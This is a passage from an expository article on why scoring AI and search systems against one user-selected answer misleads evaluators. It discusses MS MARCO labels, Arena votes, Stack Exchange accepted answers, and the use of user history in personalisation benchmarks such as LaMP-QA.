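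Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. If they had returned to the same table every day, most might well have chosen the rightmost pair again, which would have looked like a stable preference for that pair.

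## What goes wrong when systems are scored against one selected answer

Suppose the database records the walk-and-jog plan as the right answer to the runner's question, and a new system answers the same question. The runner is not there to judge the new answer, so the evaluator has to score it against the one she picked.

### From a pick to a score

The simplest scoring method counts shared words. For a short example, suppose the stored answer is "Walk two minutes, jog one minute on grass, and stop if the knee swells." F1, a common overlap score, is the harmonic mean of the share of the new response's words that appear in the stored answer and the share of the stored answer's words that appear in the new response. Each text here has 14 words, so the two shares are equal.

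| New response | Shared words | F1 | Suits her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk two minutes, jog one minute on grass, and continue if the knee swells. | 13 of 14 | 0.93 | No |
| Strengthen the leg for six weeks before you run, and rest if it hurts. | 3 of 14 | 0.21 | Yes |

The advice to carry on with a swollen knee gets a nearly perfect score, which is a false acceptance. The strengthening plan, which shares only the words "the", "and" and "if" with the stored answer, is a false rejection.

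Embedding similarity is less sensitive to wording. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a · b / (|a| |b|). A paraphrase of the walk-and-jog plan now scores well. The strengthening plan still loses marks, and a better similarity measure would not change that, because the plan recommends something different. *Fréchet Distance for Offline Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems with Sparse Labels* (2024) proposes an embedding-based score for web searches in which most good results have no label. Such a score can help an unlabelled text that resembles a labelled one, but not a good text that takes a different approach.

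If the system ranks existing responses instead of writing its own, the evaluator can score it by where it places the pick. The reciprocal rank is 1/r when the pick is in position r. A system that ranks the walk-and-jog plan second scores 0.5 whether it puts the strengthening plan or the advice on hills first, even though the advice on hills is bad for her knee.

The evaluator can also score wins and losses, and then a reward model loses a point whenever it rates the strengthening plan above the plan the runner picked. With the utilities used earlier, she would prefer the strengthening plan 48 per cent of the time.

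On Arena, users vote on the new responses directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Arena scores these votes with the Bradley-Terry model because a simple average of wins would favour systems that faced weak opponents. A loss in such a vote is a fair record of which response the user preferred, and it becomes a false rejection only if someone concludes that the losing response was bad.

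### How the worse system can win

Suppose ten kinds of response would suit the runner and she picked one of them. System A gives her a suitable response 90 per cent of the time, spread evenly over the ten kinds. System B does so only 50 per cent of the time, but it writes the kind she picked 30 per cent of the time.

| Response | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, and of the kind she picked | 9% | 30% |
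| Suitable, but of another kind | 81% | 20% |
| Unsuitable | 10% | 50% |

An evaluator who counts matches with her pick gives B 30 per cent and A 9 per cent, so B scores much higher even though half its responses are unsuitable for her. The match rate is the share of a system's responses that are suitable, multiplied by the share of those suitable responses that are of the picked kind. That is 0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 0.6 for B. A's developers could raise its score tenfold by making it write only walk-and-jog plans, without making any more of its responses suitable.

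The better system also has more false rejections. Of the responses the evaluator marks as wrong, 89 per cent of A's would have suited the user, compared with 29 per cent of B's.

Partial credit helps only if it goes to suitable responses. If every suitable response of another kind received a fraction c of a full mark, and unsuitable ones received nothing, A would score 9 + 81c and B would score 30 + 20c, so A would overtake B once c exceeded about 0.34. In the word-overlap example, however, the harmful plan scored 0.93 and the suitable one only 0.21.

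### A test on web search

The closest large-scale test of this problem dates from 2021 and concerns web search, not personalisation. MS MARCO is a Microsoft dataset of questions that people typed into Bing, with 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, an assessor saw ten candidate passages together and marked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. The assessors did not have to find every passage with an answer, and apparently nobody asked them to pick the best one. Research groups then competed on a public leaderboard that scored their systems by mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how near the top they placed the marked passage. Developers commonly train search systems on the same data, and *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) notes that when they do, they assume all the unmarked passages are wrong.

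In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) examined the 6,980 questions in the dataset's development set, 94 per cent of which had only one marked passage. They tested a search system that had by then fallen to thirtieth place on the leaderboard. It ranked the marked passage first for 1,868 questions. For the other 5,112, paid crowd workers saw the system's top passage and the marked one side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that "best answers the question".

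The workers preferred the system's passage to the marked one 58.6 per cent of the time. A system that always returned the marked passage would get a perfect leaderboard score, but people would more often prefer the thirtieth-place system's result when the two differed.

Arabzadeh and colleagues estimated how often crowd workers make mistakes. When the system's top passage was the marked one, they had workers compare it with the system's second passage, and the workers preferred the top passage 65.7 per cent of the time. If the top passage was always better, the workers were wrong about a third of the time. Random errors at that rate would pull any result towards an even split, so the true preference for the system's passages could be closer to three quarters.

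Two of their examples show different ways a label can fail. One person had asked for the steps of a waltz, and the marked passage referred to a missing diagram and gave only the leader's steps. Almost anyone could choose a better passage for that question. Another person had typed "what is ladder move". The marked passage was about climbing the career ladder, while the workers preferred one about an instruction in ladder logic, a programming language for industrial machines. Only the person who typed the question knows which passage answers it, so the workers' preference is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Questions that need a personalised response are more like this second example.

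The researchers then tested whether better labels would change the leaderboard. For 500 questions, they pooled the marked passage with the top passages from leading systems and paid for 4,210 comparisons. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new right answer. They rescored 16 systems against the new answers and compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

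Kendall's tau between the system rankings on the old and new labels was 0.65, so about 21 of the 120 pairs of systems switched order. The system that ranked first on the old labels fell to seventh on the new ones. A system that always returns the passage marked in the old labels scores 1 on those labels by definition, but it scored only 0.332 on the new labels, lower than 12 of the 16 real systems.

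The new labels still usually gave only one right answer per question, and each new answer had to come from the pool, which favours the systems whose passages were in it. Arabzadeh and colleagues propose keeping the single label but replacing it whenever a system finds a passage that people prefer. Any competent reader can make that comparison for web search, but for the runner's question the evaluator would have to call her back for each new system, which storing her pick was meant to avoid.

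### The defence of single labels

Single-answer labels can be wrong for many questions and still rank systems in roughly the right order. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) tested this with fuller judgments of MS MARCO passages. TREC is a series of search evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. Its assessors graded passages on a four-point scale, producing a final set of 9,260 judgments for 43 questions, or more than 200 per question. The two kinds of label generally agreed, and the paper concluded that leaderboard results were "at least somewhat indicative" of results with full judgments.

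The same system came first by both measures, and the weakest systems were mostly the same, but the rankings differed more in the middle. One system fell from fourth on the full judgments to twelfth on the single labels, while another rose from eighteenth to sixth. Some of this difference comes from the scoring formulas, which were not the same for both measures. The choice of questions may also have made the single labels look better. NIST considered only questions for which at least half the systems had found the labelled item, which removed some of the cases where the label was most likely to be poor.

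In *MS MARCO* (2021), Craswell, Mitra and colleagues defended the leaderboard on other grounds. They redrew its questions at random 1,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time. The top passage-ranking system stayed first in 72.7 per cent of the draws and never fell below third, so its high rank was not due to a lucky set of questions. But every draw used the same labels, so the test could not detect a fault shared by the labels.

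The same paper also includes a check with different labels. On 45 questions with full TREC judgments, the top system on a companion leaderboard for whole documents had an expected rank of fifth or sixth, depending on the formula. With single labels on the same questions, it ranked third or fourth, so the small sample accounts for part of its fall from first place. The researchers suggest that some rivals may have trained on earlier TREC judgments.

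Later work has weakened this defence, because even the full judgments were incomplete. *Rank1* (2025) reports that new search models scored badly on the 2019 test, and that the researchers then checked the passages for which the models had lost marks. Of the passages that one model had ranked in its top ten and no assessor had judged, 86.8 per cent were relevant. Once the researchers added the missing judgments, the new models generally came out ahead. They concluded that the original test could no longer be used to distinguish between the best systems.

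Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how this problem grows as systems improve. They studied chatbots that search for documents before they answer. When a search returns none of the labelled documents, it is convenient for testers to assume that the answer is missing and the chatbot should decline to reply. That assumption was correct in 68 per cent of such cases with the weakest of four search methods, but in only 10 per cent with the strongest.

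A language model made these judgments, but a blind audit by a different model found a similar decline, from 70 to 21 per cent. The researchers also had a small language model answer from the supposedly useless documents. When the judge had found the answer in them, the small model answered correctly 62 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without any documents.

Kochergin and Konovalov acknowledge that much of the decline follows from arithmetic. A strong search method seldom fails, so most of its apparent failures come from faulty labels. The runner's pick causes the same problem for System A. A single label may therefore be good enough to tell a poor system from a decent one but still mislead an evaluator about which of two good systems is better.

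### Noise and bias

Testing when more questions help requires a dataset in which almost every right answer is labelled. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from Wikipedia. The dataset's 1,196 queries ask for members of a group, such as journals about linguistics, and average about 50 labelled passages each. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and human raters agreed with 84.7 per cent of a sample of them. The researchers ranked twelve search systems using all the labels, then again using only one label per query.

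| How the single label was chosen | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| At random from all the right answers | 3.2% |
| Most popular article | 15.1% |
| Shortest passage | 15.1% |
| First right answer found by another search system | 19.2% |
| Longest passage | 22.75% |

One randomly selected label per query was enough to rank systems, but problems arose when the selection method favoured some of them. QLD, a word-matching system, ranked first when the labels came from BM25, another word-matching system, and last when they came from any of four systems that work differently. Rassin and colleagues excluded the system that found the labels from each ranking, so a system could benefit from labels it had not supplied. Even among pairs of systems with clearly different true performance, 17.1 per cent were ranked in the wrong order when a search system had selected the labels.

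The two systems that answered the runner show why. Suppose an evaluator collects users' picks on thousands of questions, each with ten suitable kinds of response. On every question, system B writes one favoured kind 30 per cent of the time and the other nine a total of 20 per cent of the time, split evenly. Users pick at random from the suitable responses they see, and the evaluator discards any set in which nothing suits the user. The result depends on which system wrote the candidates.

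| Candidates written by | Picks of B's favoured kind | A's match rate | B's match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| System B | 60% | 9% | 19% |

When A supplies the candidate answers, users' picks are spread evenly over the ten kinds, and averaging ranks the two systems correctly. If the candidates come from B, the worse system, B scores ten percentage points higher than A however many users take part. After 10,000 questions, the margin of error on each score would be less than one percentage point, so the wrong result would look conclusive. B scores higher than A once about a quarter of the picks are of the kind B favours.

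Evaluators can reduce this bias by taking candidates from several unrelated systems and leaving out any system they intend to rank. They have less control over biases in how users choose. Longer responses were more likely to be chosen in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, and selecting the longest passage produced the most errors in the Wikipedia test. The two settings are too different for the 22.75 per cent figure to apply to both, but averaging will not remove a shared preference for length in either.

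Random slips by users do less damage. Suppose each stored pick names the wrong one of two responses with probability 0.2, whichever system is under test. A reward model that predicts users' true preferences with accuracy a will then match a share of the picks equal to

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

Two models with true accuracies of 70 and 80 per cent would score 62 and 68 per cent. The smaller gap takes more picks to detect, but the better model still scores higher on average.

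### Too few picks to rank systems for one user

Averaging over many users shows which system is best for the average user, but to find the best system for the runner, an evaluator can average only over the runner's own picks.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared language model rankings based on individual users' Arena votes with the ranking based on everyone's. Of the 13,383 users in a public dataset, only 115 had cast at least 25 votes. These active users had typed an average of 59 different queries each. The researchers ranked 20 models separately for each active user, leaving out models the user had not voted on. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores slightly after each result. The researchers concluded that a global leaderboard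 is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

Each user cast too few votes to support that conclusion. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a user with 59 votes has not seen most of them. Each model would appear in about six of those votes. A model that would win 60 per cent of its comparisons with this user in the long run has a 46 per cent chance of winning three or fewer out of six. Rankings based on so few votes would correlate weakly with the global ranking even if all users had the same tastes.

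The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 also calls for caution, because both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model may be more sensitive to individual preferences, but it could equally be more sensitive to chance. With few votes, it gives extreme scores to models that have won or lost every comparison, whereas Elo changes scores only slightly with each vote. A better test would be to split each user's votes in half, rank the models on each half, and check whether the two rankings are more similar to each other than to the global ranking.

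The study does offer some evidence that users really differ. A program that predicted a user's Elo ratings from the topics and style of their queries made errors 35 per cent smaller than those from using the average ratings for everyone. For Bradley-Terry scores, the improvement was 12 per cent. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen the program's design based on its results for the same 18.

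A standard calculation shows how many picks a reliable answer would take. Suppose a user prefers system A to system B in 55 per cent of comparisons, and the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The number of comparisons required is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. That is about thirteen times the average number of queries from the active Arena users and twice the maximum, and it covers only one pair of systems. Larger preferences are easier to detect. A 60 per cent win rate takes about 190 comparisons and a 70 per cent win rate about 47, so an average active user could reveal a strong preference by spending every vote on the same two systems.

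Small differences matter here because Fradkin and colleagues predicted that users' personal favourites would beat the best overall model 55 per cent of the time. Arena's public log has more than enough votes to detect such a difference across all users. But few individuals will ever make the 780 comparisons between two systems needed to detect it for one person, and the systems would probably have changed before they finished.

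Gârbacea and colleagues suggest separate rankings for different types of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. Each ranking would have many more votes, but it would replace the runner's preferences with those of people who ask about similar topics in a similar style and may not have bad knees.

### Wrong options that are built to be wrong

A multiple-choice test can avoid most false rejections if its designers write the wrong answers themselves. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, did this for PersonaMem, a test of whether chatbots use what a user has told them. It has 20 invented users whose circumstances and tastes change over time, more than 180 simulated conversation histories, and about 6,000 questions. Each question has four responses, one that fits the user's current situation and three that rely on facts that are outdated or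 irrelevant to the user.

In one example, a user who likes pizza later develops a gluten allergy and starts looking for gluten-free food. When this user asks for a suggestion, ordinary pizza would be a wrong answer because of the allergy in the user's history. By contrast, the three unpicked responses to the runner's question were all meant to help her, and an evaluator's only reason to think they are bad is that she picked something else.

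Jiang and colleagues also removed every question that a model could answer correctly without seeing the history. Three annotators then checked 90 questions and, by majority vote, found the official answer correct for 97.8 per cent. They judged it better than all three alternatives for 90.0 per cent. The annotators agreed only moderately on that second judgment, which the researchers attributed to its subjectivity. So even with options designed to be wrong, the official answer may not be clearly the best for about one question in ten. The check was also small, and all 90 questions came from a single invented user.

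The leading models of spring 2025 answered about half the questions correctly, while guessing would get 25 per cent right, though those scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do. In the main test, a model reads all four responses and picks one, so it never has to write a good response itself.

This kind of test covers only mistakes that its designers can define in advance. For the runner, they could offer the walk-and-jog plan alongside advice that ignores her knee, advice for an injury that has since healed, and advice for someone who prefers to swim. A system that chose the walk-and-jog plan would show that it can use what she said about herself. But the designers could not include the strengthening plan as a wrong option, because it would suit her too, so the test can't show which of the two plans she would rather have.

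## Accepted answers on question-and-answer sites

Most of the picks described so far came from people taking part in a study. People also pick answers in the ordinary course of getting help. On Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, anyone can post a question for others to answer. The asker can then mark one answer as accepted. Other readers vote answers up or down, and an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Researchers can therefore study a huge number of single picks at little cost, alongside a crowd's opinion of the same answers. (The sites also hold askers' past questions and their own accounts of what they need, which researchers use in other ways.)

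An accepted answer has two advantages over an annotator's pick. The asker doesn't have to accept anything, so accepting an answer is some evidence that it was good enough. The asker can also try the advice first. The runner with the old knee injury, for example, could post her question on the network's Physical Fitness site, follow one of the suggested plans for six weeks, and accept that answer once she knew her knee could handle the training.

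### What the mark can mean

According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance means that the asker received an answer that "worked for them personally". Microsoft, which runs a similar site, tells its users that an accepted answer is not always the best one and that other people may prefer another. By these definitions, the accepted answer is acceptable to the asker, but the other answers may be too, so acceptance alone does not justify scoring them as wrong.

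The sites have not always explained consistently what accepting an answer means. *Accepted answers*, a post on the network's own discussion site, points out that a label describes the accepted answer as the one the asker thought best, while an introductory page describes it only as one that worked for the asker. An asker who follows the label compares the answers and picks the best, while one who follows the introduction can stop at the first answer that solves the problem.

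There is some evidence for both habits. *An empirical assessment of best-answer prediction models in technical Q&A sites* (2019) notes that the accepted answer is often the fastest of several good-enough ones. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) reports that answers can start arriving after about 21 minutes, while askers typically accept one within a day. The gap may mean that askers weigh up the answers, or that a usable one takes that long to arrive.

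Some askers accept an answer to thank its writer, who earns 15 reputation points, while the asker earns two. In a discussion that Stack Overflow opened in 2021, a user of Worldbuilding, a site about invented worlds, said they had accepted a few answers just because the writer had tried to help. Nobody can test advice about an invented world, so acceptance on that site can hardly mean that the answer worked.

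The lack of an accepted answer is even harder to interpret. The asker may have found nothing suitable or may never have come back to the site. Askers can change which answer they accept at any time, but Stack Overflow warns that they might not do so when a better answer appears.

### Which answers the asker could have seen

In a study, the evaluator knows which responses the user saw. On these sites, answers can arrive over hours or years, so the evaluator may not know which ones the asker saw before choosing. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) found in *The Myopia of Crowds* that 42 per cent of questions had received only one answer. If the asker accepts that answer, the choice doesn't show that they preferred it to any other. The median wait for the answer that the asker eventually accepted was about four and a half hours, so a better answer posted a week later could easily have come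 too late.

Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, tried to reconstruct which answers each asker could have chosen from. They were testing whether askers favoured answers by men or by women, so they needed questions where the asker could have seen at least one of each. They didn't have exact acceptance times, so they made two versions of the data. In one, they assumed that askers accept an answer as soon as it appears, which limits the candidates to that answer and earlier ones. In the other, they included everything posted within a day of the accepted answer. The choice of assumption matters a good deal, because the extra day roughly doubled the number of usable questions, from 24,496 to 48,268.

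They also had workers with technology-related jobs choose between two answers to the same question without seeing votes or usernames. On 184 questions, the workers' combined choice matched the accepted answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The workers often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Askers may have chosen poorly in some of the mismatches, but in others they may have chosen well for reasons the workers couldn't see, since only the asker had the broken program to fix.

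The layout of the page may influence askers as well. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *The myopia of crowds*, analysed choices on 250 Stack Exchange sites. An answer's position on the page and its share of the answers' total word count were the features most strongly associated with being chosen, and both associations were stronger for askers than for voters. By default the sites list answers by score, so the top answer may simply be better, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot fully separate quality from convenience. In the data of Amendola and colleagues, the accepted answer was the longest 63 per cent of the time, in candidate sets averaging just over two answers.

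Votes also depend partly on which answer the asker accepted. Burghardt and colleagues found that readers were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which acceptance drew votes to the accepted answer and away from rivals that had scored as well or better. Even so, the 2016 version of Burghardt and colleagues' paper reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance, so askers and voters must often favour different answers.

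### Disagreement with the crowd as a sign of personal taste

In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for treating an asker's acceptance of an answer as a personal signal. They study questions where the asker accepted one answer but voters scored another higher. They argue that if both answers are good, the difference reflects what that asker needed. In one of their examples, the asker accepted a code-based solution while voters much preferred a conceptual explanation.

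From 6.8 million Stack Exchange questions, they kept those of 15,963 users who had each posted at least three with such a disagreement. This left 626,786 questions. For each disagreement, they gave a language model the question, the answers and up to 50 of the user's recent questions, told it which answer the user had accepted, and asked it to explain why. Several models then condensed the explanations into six factors:

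- **Cognitive trust:** whether the answer is credible enough for this user.
- **Situational anchoring:** whether it addresses the user's exact circumstances.
- **Schema consistency:** whether it fits what the user already knows.
- **Cognitive load management:** whether it is as simple or as complex as the user can handle.
- **Metacognitive scaffolding:** whether it helps the user to think the problem through.
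- **Affective and motivational resonance:** whether it suits the user's mood and motivation.

The benchmark covers 1,985 users. A language model writes a profile of what each user wants on the six factors, and a model judge gives an answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each. To test the method, the researchers scored the accepted answer and the top-voted answer against the user's profile and checked which scored higher. They compared this with asking a judge for a single score, with and without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and with using factors invented by a language model. The ranges below cover four groups of sites, from engineering to leisure. The last column is calculated from the published figures and leaves out ties.

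| Scoring method | Accepted answer ahead | Tie | Accepted answer ahead, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 10–19% | 75–85% | 63–75% |
| Single score with examples and reasoning | 26–31% | 55–62% | 66–74% |
| Made-up factors | 26–35% | 50–61% | 66–73% |
| Six factors from CoPA | 51–55% | 18–26% | 68–70% |

Scoring on the six factors put the accepted answer ahead far more often than the other methods did, but mostly because it produced fewer ties. When there was no tie, the accepted answer scored higher about equally often under every method. The six factors produced fewer ties partly because one score out of two has only three possible values, while six such scores have 13 possible totals. If a coin toss settled every tie, the six factors would put the accepted answer ahead 63 to 65 per cent of the time and the made-up factors 56 to 61 per cent, a much smaller gap than the first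 column suggests.

### Explanations written after the fact

The prompt identified the answer the user had accepted and instructed the model to explain why the user had chosen it over alternatives with higher scores. It didn't mention that there might be no particular reason. Wu's participants gave sensible reasons for choices they had never made, and a language model can presumably also invent sensible reasons for a stranger's choice.

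These explanations can be loose. In one published example, about a child who gives up after failing, the model gave four reasons and cited well-known psychological theories for them. Each reason described what the answer "likely" or "may have" said, although the procedure was supposed to give the model the answer's text.

Two experts checked 500 explanations and approved 97 per cent of them. They judged whether each explanation was coherent, fitted the user's history and used a real theory appropriately. A plausible but wrong explanation could meet all three criteria, and only the asker could have said whether it was true. Su and colleagues acknowledge that using language models both to extract the factors and then to score answers may introduce "epistemic circularity".

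The main test did avoid the most obvious form of circularity, because each profile was built from an earlier disagreement, not the one being scored. A second set of results shows that almost any criteria will favour the accepted answer if a model has read it before writing the profile. When profiles were built from the same question, including its answer, the made-up factors put the accepted answer ahead 46 to 53 per cent of the time, up from 26 to 35 per cent. The six factors reached 55 to 57 per cent.

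Even the cleaner test does not show that the factors capture individual taste. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that askers in general may want an answer that fixes their immediate problem, while voters want one that teaches something more widely useful. A judge that favoured practical answers for everyone would then often pick the accepted answer without any information about the asker. A sharper test would score each pair of answers against a different user's profile. If the accepted answer scored higher just as often as it did with the asker's own profile, the profiles would not be adding anything specific to the asker.

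### Which disagreements count

To find people with personal preferences, Su and colleagues chose users with at least three disagreements, but frequent askers can reach three by accident. Suppose an asker with ordinary tastes differs from the crowd on one question in five, for reasons such as haste or a slip. After 20 questions, that asker has a 79 per cent chance of at least three disagreements.

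The selection also leaves out personal choices that happen to be popular. If the runner accepted the top-voted plan because it protects her knee, while the voters liked it because it is clearly written, the data would show only that they preferred the same plan.

One reason to study cases where voters and the asker disagree is that the voters' preference is probably fairly strong. Acceptance itself attracts votes, so another answer with a higher score has overcome that advantage. The asker's preference for the accepted answer may not be as strong.

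Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, treat the same kind of data in nearly the opposite way. They want to know how much of people's shared judgement of quality a written list of criteria can capture. For the network's mathematics site, they count an accepted answer as a positive example only if it also has a score of at least three. Their model of preference puts whatever is peculiar to one person in the same leftover term as noise. That makes sense for studying shared standards, but it discards the individual taste that Su and colleagues are looking for. Neither group can tell from the accepted mark alone how much of the leftover is taste and how much is noise.

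Su and colleagues also checked whether the disagreements could have arisen because askers accepted an early answer before the top-voted one appeared. They found that 72.7 per cent of accepted answers were posted no earlier than the top-voted one, so in those cases the asker could have seen both. In the other 27.3 per cent, the top-voted answer was posted later, and posting times do not show whether the asker had already accepted an answer by then.

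Posting time could also explain the 72.7 per cent figure, because earlier answers have had longer to collect votes. If two answers are equally good and the asker accepts the later one, the earlier one could still be the crowd's favourite because of its head start. The data would then show a personal preference where there was none. Researchers could examine the timing more closely, since Burghardt and colleagues obtained acceptance dates for their study.

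### When Stack Overflow stopped putting the accepted answer first

For years, Stack Overflow showed the accepted answer at the top of the page even if others had higher scores. Users had asked for a change since 2013. In September 2021, Stack Overflow announced that it would sort answers by score instead, and said its research supported the decision. Because the decision was about which answer later readers should see first, it provides little evidence of whether the accepted answer suited the person who asked.

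Suppose the runner accepts the walk-and-jog plan, but most later visitors have healthy knees. They may well prefer the standard nine-week plan, and moving it to the top would help them, even though the walk-and-jog plan would still be right for her. Sorting by score therefore makes sense both when askers choose badly and when they choose well for needs that few readers share.

Users argued about this when the company asked whether other sites should follow. One objected that usefulness to the asker no longer mattered on the site. Another replied that the asker's problem was already solved, so answers should be ordered for new visitors. When someone claimed that a Stack Overflow experiment had shown askers to be the least qualified to choose, a third user pointed out that the experiment had not been designed to test that.

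The company let each site decide whether to keep the accepted answer first. Parenting, Interpersonal Skills and The Workplace, where the best advice depends heavily on the asker's situation, were among those that wanted to keep it there. Pets and Physical Fitness chose to sort by votes instead. If the runner asked on Physical Fitness, the plan that worked for her could now appear below one that would hurt her knee.

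## Why a test needs the user's history, and why it is hard to collect

A page sorted by votes puts the same answer first for every reader. A personalised system could give the runner a better answer by reading about her knee in her history, since her question doesn't mention it. In a test, the system reads the user's history before it answers, and the evaluator then scores its answer using the one the user picked.

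An evaluator who has only users' picks cannot tell personalisation from general quality. Suppose one system gives every beginner the walk-and-jog plan because gentle plans suit most people. A second system recommends the same plan because it found the questions about knee pain that the runner asked last winter. Both systems match her pick and get full marks, though only the second adapted its answer to her.

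### Asking each question three times

An evaluator can tell the two systems apart by running each question with no history, with the asker's history, and with another person's history. The first system gives the runner the same plan every time. The second gives her a standard plan with no history, the walk-and-jog plan with her own history, which mentions her knee, and perhaps a marathon schedule with a club athlete's posts.

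The run without history measures how well a system answers questions in general, according to *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026). The run with another person's history checks whether extra text alone affects the score. Ten old posts by anyone might lead a model to write a longer, broader answer, which could score higher without any personalisation.

The gap between the scores with the two histories has two parts:

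own − other = (own − none) + (none − other)

The first bracket measures how much the right history helps, and the second how much the wrong one hurts. The gap can be large even if the right history adds nothing, so the evaluator needs all three scores.

### What history added on LaMP-QA

Salemi and Zamani ran this control on LaMP-QA, where a user's history consists of their earlier Stack Exchange questions and the longer descriptions they wrote for them. A search program adds the most relevant of these posts to the prompt. A model judge then scores the answer from 0 to 1 against criteria taken from the asker's description of the new question. The system never sees this description. The table shows the average scores.

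| Model | No history | Another person's history | Asker's history | Asker's history plus planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

GPT-4o-mini with no history scores higher than Gemma with the user's history and a planner. An evaluator who compared only those two scores would prefer the system that has no information about the user.

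Salemi and Zamani report that using the asker's profile improves performance by up to 39 per cent over no personalisation and by up to 62 per cent over a mismatched profile. Both figures are for Gemma, which scored 0.457 with the asker's profile, 0.327 with no personalisation and 0.281 with a mismatched profile. Both also depend on a planner, a second language model that reads the question and the retrieved posts, then lists what the asker probably wants the answer to cover. The researchers trained the planner on the criteria for the benchmark's training questions, which are the same kind of criteria that the judge uses for scoring. The planner may therefore have learned what Stack Exchange users usually want, which would raise scores even for a user with no history.

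Without the planner, the asker's history adds 22 per cent for Gemma, 3 per cent for Qwen and 0.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Salemi and Zamani kept the 39 per cent figure in the abstract of the final version, published in November 2025, and still attributed it to the personal context.

History probably accounts for some of the planner's success, because scores rose as the researchers retrieved more of the asker's posts. To find out how much, they would need to train one planner without any history and compare the two. There is also a lot that the planner fails to guess. When the researchers gave Qwen the true criteria in place of the planner's list, its scores rose to roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times their earlier level. (The paper calls this a gain of 155 to 208 per cent, but in two of the three subject categories a gain that large would take the score above its maximum of 1, so the figures are presumably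 ratios.)

GPT-4o-mini scores 0.097 higher with the asker's history than with another person's, but 0.094 of that gap comes from the other person's history lowering its score. For Gemma, this harm accounts for only 0.046 of a 0.119 gap. On questions about lifestyle and personal development, the category closest to the runner's question, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen both did slightly worse with the asker's history than with none.

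### The wrong person or the wrong topic

Performance drops when the system uses another person's history, and Salemi and Zamani take this as confirmation that retrieved posts must come from the right user to be helpful. However, a random user has usually written about other subjects. If the control replaces the runner's history with one about medieval poetry, a poor answer might be due to the change of subject rather than the change of person.

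In *Exploring and Improving Cross- and Multi-Domain Personalized Question Answering*, Yilmazel, Zamani and Allan (2026) ran LaMP-QA with two further kinds of history that help separate these explanations: other people's posts from the same broad category as the question, and only the asker's own posts from different categories.

| Model | No history | Other people's posts, same category | Asker's full history | Asker's posts, other categories |
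|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.390 | 0.333 | 0.352 | 0.269 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.422 | 0.459 | 0.431 | 0.365 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.442 | 0.444 | 0.472 | 0.396 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.474 | 0.510 | 0.468 | 0.399 |

Every model did worse with the asker's own posts on other subjects than with no history. These posts came from the right person, so much of the harm in the original control may have occurred because the topic was wrong. In this rerun, GPT-4o-mini's tiny gain from the asker's full history also became a small loss.

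Strangers' posts in the right category helped GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 7B more than the asker's own history did, while the other two models did better with the asker's history. A system may learn from a post by another beginner with a sore knee what such people tend to worry about, which is useful but isn't knowledge of the runner herself. Her own posts might still add something. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.528 with both kinds of post, compared with 0.510 with strangers' posts alone, although the prompt with both kinds held twice as many posts. Qwen 7B did worse with both than with strangers' posts alone.

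Yilmazel and colleagues also found that some people appear in LaMP-QA under several user IDs, so a history taken from another user ID is occasionally the asker's own. They removed such matches from the pool of other people's posts. A stricter control for the runner would use the history of someone who also asks about running but has healthy knees. If a system still did better with her own history, the evaluator could be more confident that the system was using details specific to her.

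### Real histories and their gaps

In a single annotation session, a researcher could only ask the runner to describe her past, and she would probably mention whatever seemed relevant to the question. The system would then not have to find the fact about her knee among hundreds of unrelated ones.

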